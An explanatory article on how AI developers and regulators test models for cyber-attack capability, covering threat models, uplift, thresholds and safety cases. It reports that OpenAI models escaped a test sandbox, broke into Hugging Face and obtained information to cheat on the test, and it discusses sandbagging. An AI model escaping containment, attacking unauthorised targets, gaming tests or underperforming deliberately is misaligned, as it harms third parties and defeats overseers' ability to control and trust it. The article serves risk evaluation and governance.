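# How frontier AI developers and regulators evaluate AI-enabled cyber attack capability

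## What is a preparedness evaluation for cyber offence?

A preparedness evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could cause severe harm. For cyber offence, that ability is attacking computer systems, which includes finding flaws in software, breaking in, and taking control of a network. Developers run these tests under their published safety frameworks before they release a model and, for the most capable models, during development as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gave these evaluations their name, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

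Several organisations come up often in this subject. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. All three are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Irregular is a private security company that builds and runs offensive tests for developers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

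### The stages of an intrusion

Most of the tests represent some part of a real break-in. In an invented but ordinary case, a criminal group wants to extort money from a freight company.

The group begins with reconnaissance, looking up which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. One machine is a gateway through which staff log in from home, and its software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the designers never meant to allow. The vendor learned of the flaw a month ago and issued a patch, a correction to the code, but the freight company has not installed it.

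To get in, the group needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. Writing a reliable exploit for a known flaw can take weeks of skilled work, but in this case somebody has already published one. The group runs it and gains its first access. If the vendor had not known of the flaw, it would have been a zero-day, and no patch would have existed.

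Initial access rarely gives an attacker much. The group controls one gateway through an account with limited rights, so it looks for a way to gain higher privileges and finds an administrator's password in a badly protected file. The password also works on other machines, and the group moves from one to the next (known as lateral movement) until it reaches the server that manages every account in the company. It then copies the customer records, deletes the backups, encrypts the dispatch system and sends its ransom demand.

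Real attackers skip stages when they can. With a stolen password, for instance, the group would not have needed an exploit. But the sequence is regular enough that specialists call it the kill chain and have catalogued what attackers do at each stage. The catalogues that developers borrow include the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, a reference list of attackers' tactics and techniques, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

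The same stages also apply to an attack without a human operator. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, raised their privileges, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

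### From threat model to decision

Letting a model attack a real power grid to see what it can do would be irresponsible, so developers imagine an attack, derive from it a task they can score safely, and use the score to reach a decision.

Preparedness evaluations start with a threat model, a description of who attacks what target, with what resources, by what steps and with what harm. OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm and tests can measure the ability that leads to it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.

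The developer looks for the bottleneck in the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to find the steps that most obstruct an attacker, because that is where help from a model would change the outcome. Suppose nobody had published an exploit for the freight company's gateway. A group that couldn't write one would have had to stop there or find another way in, unless it had a model that could write the exploit.

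Next the developer needs a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the obstacle. It might set up forty vulnerable programs on isolated machines, ask the model for a working exploit against each, and count the successes. OpenAI calls automated tests of this kind scalable evaluations, and for each one it fixes an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the level of ability that matters. This score is different from the capability threshold, which describes what a model can do in the world, such as automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-protected target. Concluding from thirty exploits out of forty that a model can do that requires a further inference, and much of the argument in this field is about whether the inference holds.

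The conditions of the test matter as much as the task. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined adversary could get the model to do, so it tests with the strongest settings, the best available supporting tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

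The results go into a report to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders. It considers all the evidence together rather than deciding by a score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this practice across the industry but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Developers set and publish their thresholds in advance, but deciding whether a model has met one is still a matter of judgement.

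The last step is to decide on safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a model or unauthorised action by it. OpenAI requires safeguards to be in place before release for models at the level it calls High, and during development as well for those at the level it calls Critical. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

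OpenAI went through these steps in public with its model Astra. On 7 August, it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that several days of internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level. After further evaluations, it concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

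### Ability, behaviour and risk

Discussions of these results often do not distinguish between what a model can do, what it will do, and how likely anyone is to be harmed.

A model's capability is what it can do. Testers measure it with the model's refusals removed, because a real attacker may find a way around them. A model's propensity is what it will do, including whether it refuses a request for an exploit and whether it keeps to its assigned task. The two vary independently, so a highly capable model may refuse nearly every harmful request, while a weak one may comply with all of them but produce code that does not run.

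Propensity also covers what a model does when no user wants any harm. A model is misaligned when it does not behave as its developers and users intend, and CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. An obedient model that helps a criminal, for example, is dangerous but not misaligned. The models in the Hugging Face intrusion were both, because they had the skill to break in and used it against a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

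The likelihood of harm depends on many things outside the model, including who can use it and what prevents misuse. OpenAI assesses this likelihood separately from capability, taking safeguards into account, and considers two ways harm could occur. The first is that a malicious user exploits the model. OpenAI can argue that the model's refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. The second is that a misaligned model causes harm by itself. This requires different arguments, such as that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the permissions to do damage.

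The same model can therefore carry very different risks. It may be fairly safe when offered to vetted security teams through a monitored service. If it is released as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it has the same capability but no dependable safeguards, since a user can remove them. OpenAI accordingly holds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This position is reasonable, but it makes the safety argument depend more on the safeguards, which then need testing too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before they add any safety measures, after they add them, and again as close to release as possible.

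The risk begins before a model is released, as the escape in July showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for each phase of a model's life. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at scale once the public can use them.

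### Helping an attacker and replacing one

Capability comes in two forms that need different experiments. Uplift is how much more a human attacker achieves with a model than without it. Autonomous capability is what a model achieves in an attack without a person guiding its steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on these two ideas.

Uplift is a comparison, so measuring it requires a baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses the word to mean the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Developers usually count existing tools in the baseline too. If the gang in the freight case could have found its exploit with a search engine, a model that supplies the same exploit adds very little. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only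 ordinary tools, and compare how they do. Such trials are hard to run well, and *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the methodological problems.

The answer also depends on the attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's resources, such as expertise, money, access and staff, to the rungs of a ladder. Some rungs are already in place, and a model adds some of the missing ones. A novice may need nearly all of them. A state agency already has most of them, so the same model may change the speed and number of its attacks more than it changes which attacks are possible.

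Testers measure autonomous capability by giving a model a goal and some tools, usually inside a simulated network, and seeing how far it gets. These tests have no human participants or control group. The Frontier Model Forum treats full automation as a separate danger because a human operator has limited expertise and time, whereas an autonomous system could work without pause against many targets at once.

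Evidence about a model's autonomy is only a partial guide to the uplift it gives users, and vice versa. A model that can conduct a whole attack needs little more from its user than a goal, so high autonomy implies high uplift for any novice who can get the model to comply. High uplift does not imply high autonomy, because a model could teach a novice a great deal and still be unable to operate a machine itself. Testing the model alone can also understate what a skilled team could do with it. A model that gets stuck at the third stage of an attack would score badly, but an expert might fix the problem in ten minutes and let the model continue.

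### Attackers and defenders need the same skills

The vendor of the freight company's gateway had to find the flaw before it could patch it, and an attacker has to find the same flaw, by much the same methods, before writing an exploit. Software companies also write exploits against their own products to learn whether a flaw is serious and whether the repair works. Security specialists call such skills dual-use, and a test of the skill alone cannot show whether it will be used for attack or defence.

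The developers' choice of tests shows how far the overlap goes. The Frontier Model Forum's list of cyber benchmarks includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair faults in ordinary software. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited it.

There is also evidence that AI helps defenders. CSIS reports that the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

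A high score on an offensive test doesn't measure harm by itself, because harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the skill, and how soon. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, but a patch protects only the customers who install it. The freight company had left its patch uninstalled for a month, and an attacker needs only one such customer. The balance also varies by skill. Finding flaws helps both sides about equally, while staying hidden in someone else's network is useful mainly to intruders and to the professionals whom companies hire to imitate them.

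### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI introduced its first framework late that year, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* recounts, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They voluntarily promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework that includes advanced cyber threats among the key risks.

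Governments built their own testing bodies over the same period. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The United States announced its own institute the same month, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A year later the American institute founded an international network for the science of AI evaluation. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists government bodies from ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

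In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the American institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. In 2026 its name changed to CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the centre had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research on how safely particular AI systems performed. On 24 November it did publish a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February.

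## Which attackers and attacks do the tests stand for?

A developer writing a threat model chooses an attacker, the attacker's resources, a target, an attack path and a harm. In the freight company's case, changing any of these would change which test is right.

The type of attacker matters most in choosing a test. If the attacker is a novice, the developer wants to know whether a model can get them past obstacles that would otherwise end the attempt, so the obvious choice is an uplift trial with beginners. A gang that breaks into companies for a living can already clear those obstacles, so testers would do better to measure how much time and money it spends on each victim with and without the model. A state service has experts, money and patience, so a fair test pairs the model with skilled operators against a hardened target, one with current patches and strong security controls.

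The attacker can also be the model itself, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An uplift trial is useless here because there is no human attacker to help. Testers need to find out how far the model can get on its own and whether it would start an attack without authorisation.

The attacker's resources determine how many attempts a model should get in a test. A model that writes a working exploit once in a hundred tries is valuable to a group that can pay for a hundred tries and check each result, but nearly worthless to someone with one evening and a few dollars. The attacker's path into the network also matters, because it may not require an exploit. If an attacker gets in by persuading an employee to type a password into a false login page, the developer should test how well the model researches its victims and how convincingly it writes to them.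 The intended harm affects how much tests of evading detection matter. They matter more for a spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year, and has to stay hidden all that time, than for an extortionist, who needs to stay hidden only until the files are encrypted.

### Describing the attacker

Words such as "novice" and "expert" are vague unless defined. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers in seven tiers.

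| Tier | Who belongs to it | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | A person with no technical skill, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | A person with technical skill but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | A professional with 1–3 years' experience, or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
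| Cybersecurity practitioner | A specialist with 3–10 years' experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Ranked above the practitioner, with no further definition | Not stated |
| Moderately resourced state | A state, or a company that sells intrusions | $1m–$10m and several months |
| Well-resourced state | A state with its own infrastructure and custom-built systems | $10m–$1bn and years |

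A single ladder like this assumes that more skilled attackers also have more money. Ransomware gangs fit it badly, since their members may have a practitioner's skill but a budget far above $1,000. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the campaigns of one such gang, Conti, at between $1 million and $10 million.

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, avoids the problem by separately scoring an attacker's skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each of these six attributes has four or five levels, and a profile consists of one level for each. One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals with an informal leader, a budget of between $50,000 and $1 million, and less than a week to carry out the attack. They handle AI systems competently but know little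 about their target. Zhang infers that a model would help them most by filling gaps in their knowledge, and that testers should therefore measure, over several sessions, whether it speeds up the group's research on a victim.

Zhang wrote the taxonomy with open-weight models in mind. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict access if it has misjudged who would misuse it, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Zhang therefore wants developers to write down the attacker's profile before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The profile would determine the test conditions. Clever prompting is enough to represent a basic user, but an expert might retrain the model, so testers representing an expert should retrain it too.

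Developers fall far short of this. In April 2026 Zhang compared twelve developers' policies and found that the start-up Magic had given one of the most specific descriptions of a cyber attacker: someone as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Several policies, including Anthropic's and Nvidia's, described no cyber attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, had largely not made such disclosures.

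The six attributes make assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose the levels. The money boundaries are based largely on the cost of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe. The time boundaries are based partly on how long intruders stay in a network undetected, which Zhang acknowledges is different from how long they spend preparing. The worked example is also debatable, because Zhang gives the five criminals, who rent their infrastructure, a level that the taxonomy reserves for attackers who own and control theirs.

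### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Once a developer has chosen which attacker to consider, it must decide which part of the attack to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method for doing this. The researchers argue that some stages of an attack are so slow and expensive that they keep most people from attacking. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. They think the main danger of AI is that it could make those stages cheap. They compare their method, which tracks the cost of a set of typical attacks, to measuring inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods.

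To choose attacks for the tests, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes these as attempts to use AI in attacks, not all of them successful. Many are mundane, such as researching a publicly reported flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The sources included Google's analysis of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Because the records show only what attackers have already tried, and with which company's model, they are a weak guide to attacks that only a better model would make possible.

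The researchers also drew on breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They then selected seven attack archetypes that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or other information
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
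- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

For the second step, the bottleneck analysis, the researchers studied Mandiant's data and asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 or later, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. The researchers priced the days using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

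Weaponisation, in which attackers prepare their malicious code and other tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing the malware on the victim's machines took only 3%. These figures are useful for ranking the stages but aren't precise. For example, the stage in which attackers carry out their aim cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each case, but another reviewed them. The costs are those of a Google specialist rather than a criminal.

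For the third step, the researchers chose fifty challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They came from the private library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each challenge, the model received a goal and a description of the environment, and could run up to thirty commands. The fourth step was to run the tests and work out how much cheaper the model would make each stage.

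The results are out of date because they describe an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of an idea that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI at the time mainly increased their speed and scale. Eighteen months later, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's Critical level.

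The scores for separate skills still illustrate how the method works. The model succeeded in 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% of those on reconnaissance and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Flynn and colleagues emphasise the first skill because other tests often leave out how attackers hide and keep their access. But they link hiding mainly to two stages, installation and the remote control of infected machines, and the experts had assigned those stages only about a tenth of the cost in total. Under the bottleneck analysis, the 30% score for developing malware should therefore have been the greater concern.

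The fourth step is the weakest. A model that solves 40% of the puzzles about hiding doesn't make hiding 40% cheaper. The researchers proposed a "cost differential score" and listed ways to measure it, such as comparing the model's time with a human's, but they published success rates and a heat map of potential savings instead. They used judgement to turn the success rates into the heat map.

### From test results to a safety argument

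A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, designed a template for the simplest kind of safety case for cybersecurity, in which a developer argues that its model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

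The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed, and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. The first division separates conventional attacks from novel ones. The developer can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it offers evidence that it monitors for them and could withdraw the model quickly.

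For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and makes a claim about each. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice could. This is too broad to test, so the developer uses proxy tasks, such as one set of hacking puzzles about finding flaws and another about exploiting them. The narrower claims are that the model scores below an apprentice's level on each set. The evidence is the scores, plus reasons to believe that the puzzles resemble real attacks, that the apprentice's level is set correctly and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

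The template also has a place for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. A state might train the model on a private collection of flaws that the developer has never seen. The model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when the threat model includes only human attackers, but it becomes central when the model may be the attacker.

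This structure lets a critic point to the exact step that fails, but it still requires expert judgement. Experts help choose the threat models and decide whether the puzzles are realistic, and they estimate what an apprentice would have scored where nobody has run the experiment.

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot enable even those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This step looks especially doubtful because it may hold for attackers' skill but doesn't hold for the volume of attacks. A model that fails to turn a data analyst into an apprentice might still let a competent gang attack ten times as many companies. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover larger or more frequent attacks. They also leave autonomous AI, which they called speculative in 2024, to later research.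 Once a model has crossed a developer's threshold, as Astra has, the developer can no longer argue that it is incapable and has to show that its safeguards work or that the model behaves reliably.

### Adding probabilities

Each claim in the template is either true or false, although its designers admit that a developer will be more confident in some claims than in others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly criticize developers' thresholds for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. They propose using Bayesian networks instead.

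A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, and those probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. Take an invented network with two nodes. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, they expect a 50% chance that phishing doubles within a year, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. The overall probability of doubling is

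0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22%.

If tests then raise the estimate that the model writes like an expert from 30% to 80%, the same calculation gives a 42% chance that phishing doubles. The analysts can also use the network in reverse. If they had no test results but saw phishing double, they would raise the first estimate from 30% to 68%, which is 0.15 divided by 0.22.

A useful network would have many more nodes, covering attackers and defences as well as the model. Jackson and colleagues would fill them from test results, threat reports, historical data and expert opinion. They would treat an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations, using more for a more confident expert, and real data would gradually outweigh it. Analysts could then vary one node at a time to see which change would do most to push the risk past a threshold.

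Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show what the inputs could look like. In one experiment they cite, an automated system got 54% of its targets to click, the same share as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. This result can inform a node for message quality. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. That count is harder to use because it includes all kinds of phishing, so an analyst has to decide how much of the rise to attribute to AI.

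The main difficulty with the proposal is that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. Nobody can yet check the proposed network against a record of intolerable outcomes, and it goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. A figure of 42% may look more scientific than "significant uplift" while resting on the same opinions, but writing those opinions down as numbers lets others dispute them one at a time. Jackson and colleagues add that society must decide how much risk is intolerable, and that no calculation can settle the question.

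### Why volume can matter more than skill

A simple formula shows why it is risky to test for skill alone. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any dataset.

Expected yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × success rate × loss per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £1 million. The expected annual loss is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × £1 million, or £20 million. If a model makes the groups more skilled and doubles their success rate, the loss rises to £40 million. If it instead lets them make ten times as many attempts with the same skill, the loss rises to £200 million.

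Multiplying any of the formula's four factors by ten, including the number of attempts, has the same effect, so the important question is how far a model can raise each one. A success rate of 2% can rise at most fiftyfold, to 100%. The number of attempts has no such ceiling and depends largely on the labour and money each one takes. A gang whose costs fall by nine-tenths can make ten times as many attempts on the same budget, and lower costs may also bring in new gangs.

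Hacking puzzles mostly measure the success rate. To learn about volume, a developer would also have to record how long the model takes, what each attempt costs and how easily the model repeats the attack on another target, as Rodriguez and colleagues recommend. Jackson and colleagues raise a related concern about developers' thresholds, which focus on novel and spectacular attacks and could miss steady growth in ordinary ones.

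The formula doesn't account for defenders adapting. Ten times as many attempts give them ten times as many examples to learn from, so they may block a larger share of the attacks. If the success rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the loss in the high-volume case would be £50 million instead of £200 million.

It also treats each loss as separate, although many companies run the same software and one flaw can expose all of them in the same week. An expected loss of £20 million a year could mean twenty unrelated losses of £1 million every year, or a single loss of £400 million once every twenty years. An insurer could budget for the first but might not survive the second. Financial supervisors ask firms to work through events of the second kind in their cyber stress tests.

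## What level of ability counts as dangerous?

Once a developer has chosen the attacks it worries about, it must decide how capable a model has to be to warrant precautions. Developers usually express this as a capability threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum compares four ways to set a threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computing went into training, which is easy to measure, but more computing doesn't always mean more danger. A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood or severity of harm. This is closest to what people care about but very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would contribute to a particular disaster. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, which is a better guide to risk than computing and easier to measure than risk itself. Capability thresholds are the most common type for cyber. The Forum suggests that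 developers could also use computing as a first filter, then check whether each large model is materially more capable than a reference model.

### How the developers word their thresholds

The table below summarises the thresholds of the Forum's members as of January 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI is rewriting the framework but still applied that version to Astra in September. The Forum's comparison does not include xAI, which makes the Grok models.

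| Developer and level | Ability described | Uplift or autonomy | Target assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly autonomy | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Autonomy | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |
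| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift | None stated |
| Anthropic, Cyber operations | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Either | None stated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automates the complete compromise of a corporate-scale network | Autonomy | Protected to best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
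| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them | Autonomy | Popular, current software that follows best security practice |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-running scams at scale | Not specified | People and companies |
| Microsoft, High | Gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Uplift | Includes critical infrastructure |
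| Microsoft, Critical | Helps low-skilled attackers find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts carry out novel strategies | Uplift | Hardened, for the experts |
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Uplift, through automation | None stated |

Anthropic's row may be out of date, because the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The January wording shows what Anthropic was watching for before the rewrite. In 2025 the policy named cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but it set no formal cyber threshold and left open what level would require stronger safeguards.

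The thresholds can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model could carry out the whole attack on the freight company by itself, using the month-old flaw and the published exploit. That ability would not meet Meta's first threshold, because the company's machines were not fully patched, or Amazon's, because the flaw was not new. It might meet Microsoft's High level, since it would let an unskilled criminal shut down a business. Whether it met OpenAI's High level would depend on whether a company that is a month late with a patch counts as "reasonably hardened". Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm, so the result would depend on how many such companies attackers could reach.

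Developers also disagree about how serious a given ability is. Microsoft gives the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains, which combine several flaws in one attack, as an example of High, one step below its top level. OpenAI's level definitions mention zero-days only at Critical. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains High partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits that attackers can use remotely. On that reading, OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can break into, how well protected those systems are and how little help the model needs.

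Most of the thresholds concern attackers with limited skill. The Forum acknowledges that developers' frameworks generally don't discuss what state-backed groups could do with a model, even though such groups may be able to cause the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of uplift that add up, as when a model helps thousands of novices a little rather than one group a lot.

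*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that OpenAI's High level is vague and requires automation, even though models may make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything. OpenAI's definition is a little less strict than this suggests, because it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. OpenAI later partly answered the objection in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a second document introduced in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The middle cyber tier in that document repeats most of the definition of High but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

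### What crossing a threshold requires

The Forum describes the consequences of reaching a threshold only in general terms. Reaching one can lead to further assessment, stronger safeguards, or restrictions on a model's development or release. Developers with several threshold levels try to act well before the risk becomes intolerable.

OpenAI is more specific. For a model at the High level, it requires strong security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore depends on what OpenAI decides is sufficient, and OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't define that standard in advance.

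The Forum says that developers must also weigh a model's benefit to defenders, and that some frameworks consider its effect on defenders when assessing risk. But the Forum's discussion of thresholds includes no method for weighing that benefit against the help a model gives attackers. OpenAI justifies its High level on the grounds that automating attacks could upset the balance between attack and defence. Meta's second threshold goes further by including defenders' speed in the definition. A model that could exploit a new flaw in two days would cross the threshold if the vendor needed a week to find and patch the flaw, but not if the vendor, perhaps using a similar model, needed one day. This definition is closer to the harm that matters, but a model could also cross the threshold because defenders had slowed down.

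### OpenAI's Critical threshold, clause by clause

Under OpenAI's definition, a model's capability is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to develop functional zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out "novel strategies" for entire attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

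A test can settle some of this. An exploit is functional if it works when testers run it. A flaw is a zero-day if the software's maintainers confirm that they didn't know about it. Testers can also sort the flaws by severity. The requirement to cover every level presumably means that the most severe flaws must be included, since a model that found only those would be no less worrying.

"Many" is not defined as a specific number. The evidence in OpenAI's September account included expert-led tests on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to confine a web page, and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during an automated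 test of the browser component that runs JavaScript.

These are only two products, but many people rely on such software, and its makers work hard to protect it. OpenAI apparently inferred that a model able to break these could break many others. The inference is reasonable, but the account doesn't describe testing those other systems.

Testers can check whether a machine has current patches and whether its sandbox is switched on, but they can't tell whether it is "hardened" until they agree on which protections count. The Forum finds little agreement across the industry on best practice in security. OpenAI also needs to distinguish a hardened target from the "reasonably hardened" one in its High definition, and neither definition does so.

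"Critical systems" is more ambiguous still. It could mean power stations and hospitals, or software so common that a flaw in it would endanger everyone. When OpenAI explains the danger, it mentions military and industrial systems, but its main evidence concerned a browser and an operating system. In its plain-language summary of the finding, OpenAI refers to "many well-protected systems" and omits the word "critical". Even when a test shows that a model broke a particular product, people have to decide whether that product is critical.

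To judge whether a model acted "without human intervention", testers can check the logs for any help it received after it started. Deciding which human actions count as intervention is difficult, because someone chose the target, installed the tools and wrote the first instruction, and an expert may have restarted a failed run. OpenAI interprets the phrase to mean that no person guides each step, which is looser than the literal wording because a model could receive occasional help and still qualify.

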